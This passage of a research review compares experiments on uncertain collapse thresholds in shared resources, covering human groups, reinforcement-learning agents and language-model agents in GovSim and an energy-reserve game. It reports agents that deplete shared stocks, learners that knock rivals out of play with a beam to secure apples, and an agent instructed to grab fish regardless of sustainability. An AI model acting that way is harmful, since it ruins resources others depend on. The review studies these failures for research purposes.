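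The warning in the experiment was always correct and came halfway through the rounds. But Barrett and Dannenberg point out that real warning signals can miss a threshold or give false alarms, and that they tend to arrive late, when users may have few options left.

### Taking from a resource with a hidden limit

People might behave differently when they take from a resource than when they pay to prevent a loss. In *Experimental evidence of common pool resource use in the presence of uncertainty* (Ahsanuzzaman, Palm-Forster and Suter, 2022), 318 students in groups of six claimed tokens from a shared account. If a group's claims exceeded a threshold, its members got nothing that round. The account refilled before the next round, even after a collapse.

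Some groups knew that the threshold was 100 tokens. Others knew that it was equally likely to be 50, 100 or 150. The rest knew the three possible values but not their probabilities, which economists call ambiguity. Each group played 16 rounds. Some groups never communicated, while others could exchange text messages for 90 seconds before each decision in half of the rounds.

| What groups knew about the threshold | Collapses without talk | Collapses with talk | Claims above 100 without talk | Claims above 100 with talk |
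|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 5% | 23% | 5% |
| 50, 100 or 150, equally likely | 62% | 45% | 73% | 35% |
| 50, 100 or 150, unknown probabilities | 55% | 36% | 64% | 30% |

*Share of group decisions in Ahsanuzzaman and colleagues' experiment.*

The collapse rates make uncertainty look more damaging to cooperation than it was. A group that wants the highest average earnings should claim 100 tokens in all three conditions. When the threshold is uncertain, claiming 100 causes a collapse a third of the time, because the threshold is sometimes 50. The share of groups claiming more than 100 tokens is a fairer measure of overuse. Without communication, that share was 23% when groups knew the threshold and 73% when they knew only the probabilities.

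The incentive to take more is strong. Suppose the other five players claim 16.7 tokens each, their equal shares of 100. A player who does the same earns 11.1 tokens on average. A player who claims 66.7 instead raises the total to 150 and earns 22.2 on average, although the account then survives only a third of the time. If all six players are selfish and care only about average earnings, each claims 25 tokens. Players who could not communicate claimed 19.5 on average, between the equal share of 16.7 and the selfish claim of 25.

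Communication reduced overuse, but groups that could talk and knew only the probabilities still collapsed the account more often than groups that knew the threshold and could not talk.

Groups that were told the probabilities of the three thresholds did not collapse significantly more or less often than groups that were not. Ahsanuzzaman and colleagues conclude that better information may help only if it identifies the threshold with certainty. That is too strict as a general rule, since four of the ten Magdeburg groups facing the 145–155 range made certain of avoiding the loss. But partial information has to narrow the possibilities enough to change what a user gains from taking more, and knowing that three widely separated thresholds are equally likely does not narrow them enough.

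Earlier experiments on claims from a resource of unknown size had similar results. Barrett and Dannenberg reviewed them and found that people claimed more after large increases in uncertainty, while moderate increases had no significant effect. None of those experiments allowed communication. The experimenters often attributed the larger claims to biased perception, such as a belief that a resource whose size varies more is also larger on average. The guesses in Magdeburg showed no such bias, so incentives alone can cause people to fail. Both causes may have contributed to the older results.

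A refilling account leaves out the threat of a permanent loss. Botelho, Dinar and colleagues (2014), in *Time and uncertainty in resource dilemmas*, restored it in a game that ends for good the first time a group claims more than the resource holds. The resource has a new size in each round, drawn at random from a known range between α and β. If n selfish users have no later rounds to look forward to, each claims

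β/(n + 1)

If they do, and the rest of the game is worth V to each of them, each claims (β − V)/(n + 1), unless that would take the total below α. Claiming less than α in total is pointless because a total of α is always safe.

A narrower range of possible sizes makes restraint more effective, which makes the future more valuable and so gives users another reason for restraint. For example, suppose five users share a resource that holds 50 units on average. If its size can be anything from 0 to 100, they claim about 83 units between them in the last round. They claim at least 80 in every earlier round, however many rounds remain, so the resource never has more than a 20% chance of surviving a round, and V stays at 4 or less. If the size is between 40 and 60, the same users claim exactly 40 units between them, which carries no risk, until the last three rounds.

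Behaviour in Botelho and colleagues' experiment fits this pattern. Groups frequently ended the game immediately when uncertainty was relatively high, but kept the resource going for longer when it was lower. The threat of permanent loss therefore did not offset the effect of uncertainty about the limit.

### Fishers who know where the limit is

The more encouraging results come from games with a stock that lasts from round to round and a threshold whose position the users know. The design was first used in a laboratory experiment with students in Stockholm, where groups of three or four shared a stock of 50 units and could talk face to face at any time. For half of the groups, growth fell from seven units a round to one if the stock dropped below 20, and recovered only when the stock was back at 25. The other groups had no threshold. Groups with the threshold overused the stock less and came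 closer to the highest possible earnings.

Game theory had predicted less overuse with a threshold, but no difference among groups that cooperated throughout, because the best plan for a united group was the same in both versions and never took the stock below 20. But cooperative groups with a threshold earned about 86% of the possible total, compared with about 68% for cooperative groups without one. The researchers attributed this to danger making people communicate more effectively. Groups that faced the threshold were more likely to talk when they could and to reach agreements, and they shared what they knew about how the stock grew.

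The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence that behaviour differed. The researchers measured communication with questionnaires after the game, when a group that had done well might remember its discussions as more effective than they were. They also lacked answers on communication for about a quarter of the groups and filled some of the gaps with averages from groups in the same version of the game. Any difference between the two versions therefore carries over to the filled-in values.

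In *Avoiding catastrophic collapse in small scale fisheries through inefficient cooperation*, Lindahl and Jarungrattanapong (2018) ran a simplified version of the game in a fishing village in Phuket, Thailand. The 96 fishers played in 24 groups of four, using plastic fish on a table because some of them could not read. In games with a threshold, the stock grew by only one fish a round, instead of five, when fewer than 20 were left.

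Ten of the 12 groups with a threshold stayed above it. Eight of the 12 made equal-sharing agreements and kept them for the whole game, compared with four of the 12 groups without a threshold. The difference was statistically significant in an analysis that controlled for the players' ages, which supports the view that a threshold encourages agreements. Here assistants recorded the agreements during play, so the finding does not depend on the players' memories.

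Agreement did not produce good management. Groups with a threshold earned 58% of the possible maximum and groups without one earned 53%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overuse did not differ significantly either. The best plan was to leave exactly 20 fish after each catch, right at the threshold, but groups with a threshold left 33 on average. Lindahl and Jarungrattanapong found that individual fishers left more fish unused when they faced the threshold, and also when they had larger households or ate more of their own catch. A family that depends on the fish may reasonably want a safety margin, although the game had no random shocks to make one necessary.

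Both of these experiments compared a known threshold with no threshold, and neither tested uncertainty about the threshold. Their results are therefore consistent with the 80% success rate in Magdeburg when players knew the threshold.

### An uncertain event with a known location

*Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2020) reports the strongest apparent counterexample. It analyses the individual decisions of 256 fishers from four communities on Colombia's Caribbean coast, in the same field experiment that Schill and Rocha had studied at the group level. Groups of four fishers, who could talk to each other, shared a stock of 50 fish. After six ordinary rounds, the experimenters restored the stock and introduced the possibility of a climate event. Once the event happened, any stock below 28 fish would grow by only one fish a round.

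One set of groups knew that the event had happened. Another knew that it had a 50% chance of happening in each round. A third knew only that the chance was between 10% and 90%. The remaining groups continued without any event.

Fishers took less in all three versions with a possible event than in the version without one, both in number of fish and as a share of the stock. The reduction was largest when the event had a 50% chance of happening. Rocha and colleagues also scored cooperation by comparing each catch with an equal share of the fish the group could take without going below a target stock. The target was 28 fish in the versions with a possible event and 20 in the version without one. The average score did not change significantly, which suggests that fishers reduced their catches roughly in step with the smaller amount the group could safely take.

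They present this as contradicting earlier work in which uncertainty about the threshold broke down cooperation. But the fishers knew the dangerous stock level and were unsure only whether crossing it would do any harm yet. They could remove the risk by leaving at least 28 fish. Players in the Magdeburg game who faced a range of 100–200 had no such shared safe target, unless all ten contributed every chip they had.

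Safety also required an unusually small sacrifice. A stock of 28 fish grew by ten a round, just as a stock of 20 did without the event, so a group that wanted to be safe gave up eight fish once and could then catch as many per round as before. The event did not remain doubtful for long. It had a 50% chance of happening in each round and its effects were permanent, so it was 87.5% likely to have happened within three rounds.

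The experiment shows that fishers can respond to a possible danger before they know it is real. It does not support Rocha and colleagues' further conclusion that communicating the possibility of a regime shift matters more than locating the threshold precisely. The experimenters told every group facing a possible event exactly where the threshold was, so the fishers' behaviour cannot show how well they would have managed without that information.

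Even here, uncertainty weakened coordination. When the fishers did not know the probability of the event, catches within a group varied more, although groups that reached agreements coordinated better. Rocha and colleagues suggest that uncertainty can also hide free-riding, which may slow the loss of trust in a group. That could protect a resource for a while by preventing retaliation, but it could also protect whoever is overfishing.

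### Which differences matter

| Experiment | Task | Location of the threshold | Talk | Comparison and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Dannenberg | Pay to prevent a loss, once | Known, or within a range | One exchange of proposals and pledges | Wide range against known: far more failures |
| Hurlstone and colleagues | Pay to prevent a loss, over ten rounds | Known, or within a range | Two exchanges of proposals and pledges | Wide range against known: more failures |
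| Ahsanuzzaman and colleagues | Take from an account that refills | Known, or one of three values | Text messages in some rounds | Three values against known: more overuse |
| Lindahl and Jarungrattanapong | Take from a lasting stock | Known | Face to face | Threshold against none: more agreements, similar overuse |
| Rocha and colleagues | Take from a lasting stock | Known, but the event may not happen | Face to face | Possible event against none: smaller catches |

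Much of the apparent conflict comes from the different comparisons listed in the last column. An uncertain threshold can make people more careful than no threshold and less careful than a known one. Hurlstone and colleagues cite an experiment that found both effects in the same game. The experiments with fishers in Colombia and Thailand provided evidence that people behave differently when there is a threshold than when there is none. Those with students in Magdeburg and Delaware showed that groups do worse when they cannot locate the threshold.

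The type of task explains less, since uncertainty about the threshold's location led to worse outcomes both when people paid to prevent a loss and when they took from an account. Repetition does not remove the problem either. Uncertainty worsened outcomes in the Australian experiment, where groups played ten rounds, and in the game by Botelho and colleagues, where groups could play until they destroyed the resource. The effect was weaker in the Australian experiment than in Magdeburg, but the two differed in group size, payoffs and the width of the range as well as the number of rounds, so repetition may not be the reason.

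The effect of communication is harder to separate from the other differences between the experiments. The Magdeburg players could exchange only numbers, anonymously, and the Delaware students had 90 seconds of text messages. The fishers sat around a table with people from their own community and could talk throughout. They also played in groups of four instead of six or ten, and they saw the stock after every round. Any of these conditions might have helped them cope with a threshold they could not locate. The experiments also cannot separate the effect of the participants' experience from that of the game, because the fishers and the students faced different kinds of uncertainty.

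A more direct test would be to give groups of fishers the Colombian stock and the same freedom to talk, but tell some groups that growth drops below 28 fish and others only that it drops somewhere between 20 and 36. Staying safe would also have to mean giving up enough catch to make overfishing tempting. If the groups told only the range held back as much as the others, face-to-face talk or experience with a real fishery would be a plausible reason. If they overfished, the better explanation for the restraint in Colombia would be that the fishers knew where the threshold was.

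## Do artificial agents stop before the threshold?

Selfish agents can have good reasons to limit what they take near a threshold, and some groups of people do so when they know where it is. The behavior of artificial agents has ranged from conserving a resource for a whole run to emptying it in the first month. What we can learn about thresholds from these results depends on what the agents knew and what they could gain by taking more.

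### Learners in an orchard

In the apple game that Perolat and colleagues built, an empty spot's chance of growing a new apple depends on how many apples lie within two squares of it.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

*The waits assume that the number of apples nearby stays the same.*

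Picking one apple from a cluster of three cuts the regrowth rate around it from 5% to 1%.

Twelve agents learned at the same time on an open map. Each had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of every action from a picture of the agent's surroundings. Each agent earned rewards only for the apples it collected. The discount factor was 0.99 per step, so an apple 100 steps away counted for 37% as much as one within reach. The agents could also fire a beam that removed any agent it hit from the game for 25 steps. Hits did not directly reward or penalize either agent.

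For roughly the first 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful because the agents moved largely at random and harvested badly. Then they learned to head straight for the densest patches, and the stock began to collapse in every episode. At the worst point, no apples were left about halfway through the episode. Although each agent had become better at harvesting, together they collected fewer than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.

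The harvest began to recover after about 1,500 episodes because the agents had learned that removing a rival left more apples for themselves, not because they held back. At first they fired the beam mainly when apples were scarce, but later they fired it when apples were plentiful too. With some agents always out of play, the rest could harvest freely without exhausting the stock, and the total harvest rose slightly above its starting level. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the trained agents frequently ran out of apples before an episode ended.

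In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents had a beam. It took over a small territory, kept the apples there growing and collected more than the others, which stripped the rest of the map. Perolat and colleagues then gave every agent a beam and added walls that enclosed four regions, each with a single entrance. The first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the rewards for a long time. Its lead faded when the regions were equally productive, but the others never caught up when one region was richer. Learning first gave no advantage when the regions had extra entrances or there were no walls.

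The territory result is good evidence for the incentive view. The agent that could keep others out conserved its apples, while agents that used the same learning method on the same map but had to share did not. A lone agent on a smaller map also learned to harvest sustainably, although an agent moving at random there sometimes took every apple. But sharing also meant that each of the twelve agents had to learn while the other eleven kept changing their behaviour, a problem that affects an agent guarding a territory less. The experiments do not separate this effect from the effect of incentives.

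### Learners that pay to avoid a disaster

The apple agents could learn about collapse only by running out of apples. In *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity*, Merhej, Melo and colleagues (2022) tested how learners respond when the risk of disaster changes. They drew groups of six from a population of 200 agents. Each agent paid either a tenth of its wealth or nothing, and a group was safe if at least three members paid. Otherwise each member risked losing 70% of what it had left. The agents saw only their own actions and rewards.

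The agents learned by a simple rule that psychologists and economists use to model people. Each agent kept a score for every action and chose each action with probability proportional to its score. After each game, the agent reduced all its scores a little and added its payoff to the score of the action it had taken.

The payoff was the change in the logarithm of an agent's wealth. On that scale paying costs 0.105 and a disaster costs 1.204, so paying benefits a selfish agent only if

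chance that its payment is decisive × risk of disaster > 0.0875

A payment is decisive when exactly two of the other five members pay. If all of them are equally likely to pay, this happens at most 35% of the time. A selfish agent among identical others therefore never gains by paying when the risk is below about 25%.

Groups reached the target more often when the risk was higher, which is consistent with a fear of collapse. Unequal risk made success harder in some cases. When the average risk was 10%, groups did worse if half the population faced a risk of 20% and the other half faced none. When the average was 30% or more, a difference of the same size hardly mattered. At an average of 50%, larger differences reduced success. Agents at low risk cut their contributions by more than agents at high risk raised theirs, and success fell most sharply when half the population carried all the risk.

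The agents did not reach an equilibrium, because at every risk level any one of them would have done better by paying nothing while the rest carried on as before. Merhej and colleagues suggest that the agents missed this because many of them were changing their behaviour at once. If several agents pay less at the same time, more groups fail, and paying less no longer looks profitable. Imperfect learning can therefore protect a group as well as ruin it. These groups could fail repeatedly without lasting harm, since every agent began each game with its full wealth.

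### The first language-model fisheries

The early GovSim results are now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2024 or earlier. Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models. In each run, five copies of one model shared a lake, a pasture or a river that their factories polluted. The three scenarios used the same arithmetic, and the researchers ran each model five times in each scenario.

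| Model | Lake | Pasture | River | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |

*Share of runs in which the resource lasted all 12 months, from Piatti and colleagues.*

No other model kept a resource going for 12 months in any run. Seven of them, including Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3-70B, exhausted all three resources in the first month every time. Agents first talk after the first harvest, so broken agreements did not cause these collapses.

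The incentives were the same in all three stories, so they alone cannot explain the results in the table. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake was easier because it involves a single quantity, whereas the other stories require agents to relate two, such as sheep and grass. In separate tests of reasoning, models that had to choose a harvest without group discussion picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Differences in these scores accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models. Models that were better at calculating the sustainable limit also survived longer. But more capable models tend to be better at many things, so these correlations do not prove that miscalculation caused the collapses.

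A newcomer with a different goal could also cause a collapse. Piatti and colleagues gave four GPT-4o agents three months to establish a way of sharing, then added a fifth that they had told to make money and not to care whether any fish remained. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs, the newcomer took a large first harvest, then smaller ones after the others objected.

### Giving agents the limit

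Piatti and colleagues also tried adding one sentence to each agent's memory. In the fishery, the agents read that the stock would shrink next month if everyone caught more than a given number of tons. They called the method universalization, after the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. The number is the sustainable limit, so the agents also don't have to calculate it themselves.

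Across models and stories, the sentence increased average survival by four months and each agent's average harvest by 29 units, out of a possible 120. Groups of Claude 3 Haiku given the sentence kept the lake from collapsing in all five runs and took 91% of the maximum sustainable catch.

These models more likely emptied the lake because they had failed to work out the limit from the rules than because they preferred money now to money later. The sentence did not change what an agent earned per ton, so learning the limit would have given agents with that preference little reason to stop.

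The improvement could have other causes. The sentence invites an agent to think about everyone's behaviour, which may encourage it to be fair. It also gives all five agents the same number before their first harvest, so they can coordinate without talking. To separate these effects, an experimenter could give some groups only the number and others only the moral question. Even with the number, Llama-3-70B still stripped the pasture in the first month of every run, although it began to survive every run at the lake and the river.

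Curvo and colleagues repeated the fishery simulation with three runs per model. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o survived every run, as they had in the original study, as did DeepSeek-V3, a newer model with public weights. The other nine models usually emptied the lake within two months. With the added sentence, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and both Llama-3 models went from never surviving to always surviving, and GPT-4o-mini took exactly the maximum sustainable catch.

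The story also affected how the agents behaved here. In Curvo and colleagues' reversed version of the fishery, housemates had to clear away trash, and eight of eleven models survived every run without being told the limit. Curvo and colleagues suggest loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain, as an explanation. The agents also discussed taking turns, which they never did in the fishery. They may have picked up the idea from descriptions of household chores in their training text.

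Success also depended on which models were in the group. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents sustained the lake in every run with one GPT-4o-mini agent among them, but three DeepSeek-V3 agents with two GPT-4o-mini agents succeeded in only one of three runs. GPT-4 Turbo agents never failed in groups of their own, but when one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four of them, the lake collapsed in every run.

### Higher survival in an easier game

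More recent results look much better. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave four agents a shared pool of $120 that followed the GovSim lake's doubling rule and collapsed if the remainder fell below $12. When the agents had equal power, groups of GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B survived all five of their runs. The only exception was o4-mini, which survived two of five.

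Some of this improvement comes from the game, which rewards agents for what they leave. In each round an agent's payoff is

(dollars it takes)/3 + (dollars left in the pool)/4

Taking another $3 adds 1 to the agent's payoff but also subtracts 0.75, so the immediate gain is only 0.25. In GovSim, fish earn nothing until someone catches them. Borah also limited each agent to $30 a round, so no single agent could drain a full pool. GPT-4o-mini survived every run under these rules, although it had emptied the GovSim lake in the first month of every run. These results cannot be used to measure how much better newer models are at the original task.

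Conservation in this game could also break down when one of the four agents was allowed to move last and take as much as it liked. Under that rule, groups of GPT-5 no longer survived any run and lasted 3.8 rounds on average, while GPT-4o still survived every run. A model that conserves a resource among equals may therefore fail to do so when one agent can take everything that is left.

### An energy reserve with too little inflow

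GovSim shows whether a group fails, but the pressure on its lake is always the same. *Draining the Energy Commons* reports an experiment that changed the pressure in steps. Four copies of the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3) each ran a household that produced solar power by day and needed electricity at night.

Each household had a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours by day and needed 10 at night, including 3 for uses it could switch off. It could store its surplus in its own battery or give it to a shared reserve. At night it drew on its battery first and then on the reserve, so the households together needed 11 kilowatt-hours a night from the reserve. If the reserve ran short, they had to buy expensive power from the grid.

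The reserve held up to 60 kilowatt-hours and started at 30. It followed the logistic equation, so it refilled fastest when half full. The experimenters changed only the refill rate, so that the households' need was 80%, 100%, 110% or 120% of the fastest possible refill. Each model played ten runs at each level. Each run lasted 24 rounds, but the agents were not told this.

The researchers measured the reserve gap, which is how far the reserve was below half capacity, averaged over the run and divided by half capacity. A gap of 0 means the reserve never fell below half capacity, and a gap of 1 would mean it was always empty.

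| Need relative to fastest refill | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 | Calculated selfish play, discount factor 0.90 | Calculated selfish play, discount factor 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110% | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0.356 | 0 |
| 120% | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 | 0.582 | 0 |

*Average reserve gaps in the energy experiment, beside the researchers' calculations.*

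All three models kept the reserve healthy when the refill could cover their needs and depleted it when the refill could not. At the highest level of need, the reserve became practically empty in 29 of the 30 runs, on average in round 14 for Grok, round 17 for Gemini and round 20 for GPT. Each model's households had to buy at least 93% of their grid power in the second half of the run.

The households could have saved the reserve with a small cut in electricity use. At the highest level of need, the fastest refill fell short by 1.83 kilowatt-hours a night. Each household could have covered its share by cutting about 0.46 of its 3 flexible kilowatt-hours, if we ignore a little wear on the reserve.

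### Are the agents impatient?

The researchers compare the groups to impatient optimisers because calculated selfish play preserves the reserve at a discount factor of 0.95, but at 0.90 it depletes the reserve much as the models did.

A rule with no planning fits Grok's results just as well. Under this rule, each household stores its whole surplus, switches nothing off and requests from the reserve every night whatever its battery cannot supply. Under the experiment's equations, the rule never takes the reserve below half at the two lower levels of need. At the two higher levels, it produces gaps of about 0.355 and 0.58, and at the highest it empties the reserve in round 14. Grok's gaps were 0.355 and 0.576, and its reserve ran out in round 14 on average.

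The calculated selfish play at a discount factor of 0.90 has almost the same gaps as this rule. The models' resemblance to that calculation is therefore not enough to tell whether they give the future too little weight or none. A healthy reserve at the two lower levels is also not evidence of restraint, because households that ignored the reserve's future would have preserved it too.

Grok's agents eventually cut back. Without a reserve, they would have been about 110 kilowatt-hours short over the last ten nights, yet they bought only about 28 from the grid in the whole run. They must have covered most of the difference by switching off flexible uses. By then, cutting back could not restore the reserve, but a much smaller cut early on would have saved it.

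GPT and Gemini had smaller gaps than the rule produces, so they must have held back somewhat or given some of their surplus to the reserve. When the experimenters increased the models' reasoning effort at the highest level of need, Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102, while GPT's and Grok's did not change significantly. An agent that gave no weight to the future would have little reason to act differently after more reasoning, so at least part of Gemini's failure looks like poor planning.

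The instructions may also have misled the agents. The prompt described the refill as "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full". An agent could reasonably conclude that an emptier reserve refills faster, which is wrong below the halfway point. The prompt did warn that heavy use would reduce the reserve's capacity for everyone, but not that the refill itself would fall toward zero. The agents had no record of earlier rounds, so they could not notice the refill getting smaller.

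The agents also did not know how long the run would last. An agent that expects a 10% chance of the run ending after each round has good reason to use a discount factor of 0.90, even if it values every round equally. Agents that seem impatient could therefore be making a sensible guess that the run will be short.

The researchers caution that limited planning, a poor understanding of how the reserve refills or a failure to coordinate could each produce the same pattern. Their calculations consider only fixed strategies, such as always asking for the same share of one's need, and find approximate solutions. The results establish that these groups ran down a reserve they could have kept, but they are much weaker evidence that the agents discount the future.

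### Agents that use too little

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, found that language-model agents often leave useful capacity idle. They should rarely do this if they are generally too eager to take what they can get now. In the study, sixteen agents each had one job to complete within four rounds, using either of two servers. Server B could process two jobs a round. Server A was down for the first two rounds and could then process six a round. The agents' status report was two rounds out of date, so it still listed A as unavailable after it recovered.

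In one test, the experimenters fixed the first two rounds so that twelve agents still had unfinished jobs when A recovered. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 made 1,152 choices in this situation without being told that A might recover, and they never tried A. Trying it would have meant giving up only a one-in-six chance of success at B, where all twelve agents were competing for two places. An agent that expected the others to stay at B should therefore have tried A if it thought the chance that A was working again was higher than that.

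When the status report had a more detailed layout, adding a 69-word explanation of how A could recover led Luna's agents to try A 58% of the time and Haiku's 99% of the time. With a compact layout, both models' agents almost never tried A, even with the explanation.

Evidence that A was working caused the opposite problem, crowding. In all 24 groups of nine Haiku agents with unfinished jobs, every agent chose A after reading the explanation and then learning that A had just processed a job. In each group, six succeeded, three failed and B went unused. Selfishness does not explain the crowding, because an agent that expected the others to choose A could have guaranteed its own success by choosing B. Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a number with no instructions for using it. In two models, groups completed more jobs when their members had different numbers than when they all had the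 same one, because their requests were more evenly spread.

Unlike a fishery, the servers regained their capacity every round regardless of use, so the agents could not destroy anything by overusing them. The agents' reluctance to try A is therefore not evidence of caution near a threshold, though it does count against a general tendency to take whatever is available. Agents also underused a resource that could collapse. In the original GovSim fishery, GPT-4o survived every run but caught only 59% of the sustainable maximum.

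In both the server and energy reserve experiments, the agents may respond to the current situation and give too little thought to how it will change or to what identical agents will do. A household that sees energy in the reserve draws what it needs, and an agent that sees a server listed as unavailable avoids it. The same habit can therefore lead to overuse of the reserve and underuse of the servers. This explanation remains a conjecture, because the two experiments used different models and tasks, and neither tested it directly.

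### Who had to find the limit?

The experiments differ most in what the agents knew about the limit.

| Experiment | What agents knew about the limit | Could they learn by crossing it? |
|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | Nothing in advance | Yes, with a fresh map after every episode |
| Merhej and colleagues | Nothing in advance | Yes, with fresh wealth in every game |
| Piatti and colleagues; Curvo and colleagues | The growth rule, or the limit itself with the added sentence | Only from overfishing that left enough fish to continue |
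| *Draining the Energy Commons* | The current refill, but not the level at which it is fastest | No, because they had no record of earlier rounds |
| Ezaki and colleagues | An outdated capacity report | Nothing could collapse |

Agents in GovSim could calculate the limit from the rules. Agents in the energy experiment could work out a safe amount for the coming night because they knew that four households shared the reserve and could see the expected refill. At the start of a run with the highest level of need, a quarter of that refill was 2.29 kilowatt-hours, while each household usually needed 2.75. Agents that overused the resource in either experiment had therefore failed to work out the limit or had chosen to exceed it.

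Only the reinforcement learners had to discover a harmful limit themselves, and they could cross it any number of times. Perolat and colleagues' agents ruined hundreds of maps before their harvests recovered, and the recovery relied on agents removing one another. Merhej and colleagues' agents did not need to identify the limit, because they learned only how often to contribute.

There is even less evidence for language-model agents. Gupta and colleagues come closest to testing this. Their agents must infer the effects of their fishing from the results, but the resource has no hidden point at which growth suddenly drops. Ezaki and colleagues studied the discovery of spare capacity, but agents could test that capacity safely. None of these experiments gave agents a single resource with a hidden limit and no second chance after crossing it.

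## Does communication prevent overshoot?

Communication lets users of a shared resource exchange facts about how it grows, agree on how much to take in total, divide that amount among themselves, and persuade one another that they will comply. How much this helps depends mainly on whether a selfish user would keep the agreement.

### Promises worth keeping

Diekert's five farms share a reservoir with a known limit of 50 units. A farm that expects the other four to take ten units each does best by taking ten itself. The farms therefore only have to agree on their shares and trust one another to keep to them. Without an agreed division, they could ruin the reservoir by accident. If each farm took 11 units because it thought that was fair, the total would be 55.

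Even here, a promise alone is weak evidence that a farm will show restraint. A farm that planned to empty the reservoir would make the same promise, because it would get 60 units if the others believed it and only 20 if every farm grabbed. The promise is still credible because a farm that trusts its neighbours has nothing to gain by breaking its word.

Talk is much less effective at preventing overshoot in the earlier one-period game, where the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 120 tons. Five users can agree on a total of 60 tons and promise to take 12 each, but any one of them can still gain by taking far more.

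Sharing facts can remove that temptation. Suppose the users pool their records and find that the limit is between 60 and 70 tons. Taking 12 tons each is then certainly safe, while a user who takes 13 has a 10% chance of getting nothing and so averages only 11.7. This makes restraint an equilibrium even without punishment. But users may lie, since one who knows the limit is high can gain by claiming it is low and taking what the others leave.

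### Bargaining between rich and poor

Agreeing on shares is harder when users start from different positions. In a 2011 experiment that Hurlstone and colleagues describe, Tavoni and colleagues tested whether pledges help. Groups of six people, each with €40, had ten rounds to pay a total of €120 into a common account. If they fell short, they had a 50% chance of losing all their remaining money. A computer chose the payments in the first three rounds. In unequal groups, it made three players pay €4 a round and the other three nothing, so the "poor" players entered round four with €28 and the "rich" with €40. In some groups, players could announce in rounds four and seven how much they intended to pay by the end.

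| Starting positions | Success without pledges | Success with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 70% |
| Unequal | 20% | 60% |

*Share of groups that reached the target in the experiment by Tavoni and colleagues.*

After round three, an unequal group still had to find €84, or €28 for each pair of one rich and one poor player. If the group paid nothing more, a rich player would keep €20 on average and a poor player €14. Both gain from reaching the target if the rich player pays between €14 and €20 of the €28 and the poor player pays the rest. Within that range, each side would like the other to pay more. If the poor players expect the rich to pay less than €14 each, they do better to pay nothing more.

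Without pledges, the rich players kept paying much less than the poor. Hurlstone and colleagues attribute the improvement to rich players signalling that they would make up the difference, and to poor players trusting them. Each version had only ten groups, though, so even if pledges had no effect, a gap as wide as the one between two and six successes would appear in about one experiment in six.

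Everyone in this game knew the target. In their review of similar experiments, Hurlstone and colleagues report that proposals, pledges and payments match closely when players know the threshold. When players do not know it, they pledge less than they propose and pay less than they pledge. The Magdeburg players likewise kept making promises after they no longer had an incentive to keep them.

Communication can also keep willing contributors from giving up. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports an experiment in which messages about players' feelings and expectations helped cooperative players keep contributing when their group had fallen behind. The messages did not change the behavior of genuine free riders. The Stockholm fishery game study suggested that danger itself may make people communicate better, but a group with several determined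 free riders needs more than encouragement.

### What language-model agents talk about

Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly discussion from GovSim for the four models that had sustained a resource in more than 10% of their runs. Agents that could talk overused the resource 21% or 22% less than agents that could not (the study gives both figures). In most conversations, the agents settled on a limit at or below the sustainable yield.

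Negotiation made up most of the dialogue (62% in the study's introduction, 54% in its detailed breakdown). In the breakdown, another 45% was sharing information and proposing solutions, and only 1% was excuses or punishment, so the agents said almost nothing to hold one another to account. These proportions are approximate because GPT-4 Turbo categorized the remarks, and it agreed with a human reader on 72% of a sample of 100.

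The test included only models that already had some success, and communication could not have prevented collapse in groups that emptied the lake before their first discussion. The reported comparison also measures overuse, so it does not show how many more resources survived because of communication.

The greedy newcomer shows how much damage one agent can do between discussions. Piatti and colleagues ran five simulations in each of the three stories, so the drop in survival from 53.3% to 33.3% means that five of the 15 runs succeeded instead of eight. That is a small difference in so few runs, but the average catch also fell by almost half, from 66 units to 34.8, and the catch was divided much less equally.

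Suppose four agents take 10 tons each from a full lake and a newcomer takes 30. The lake holds 60 tons the next month, and the five agents would take 50 of them if each kept to the old limit of 10. The group must now agree on 6 tons each to keep the stock at 60, or 2 tons each to refill the lake within a month. The original four must give up part of their own catch while persuading the newcomer to take less. If the newcomer takes 60 tons in its first month, the lake is empty and a later agreement cannot restore it.

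### Agreeing on the wrong number

Trust should make agreement easier. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by describing the agents' relationships in their prompts. Some GovSim agents were told that they liked or trusted one another, or were open to one another's opinions, and others were told the opposite. The rules of the fishery and the discussion stayed the same.

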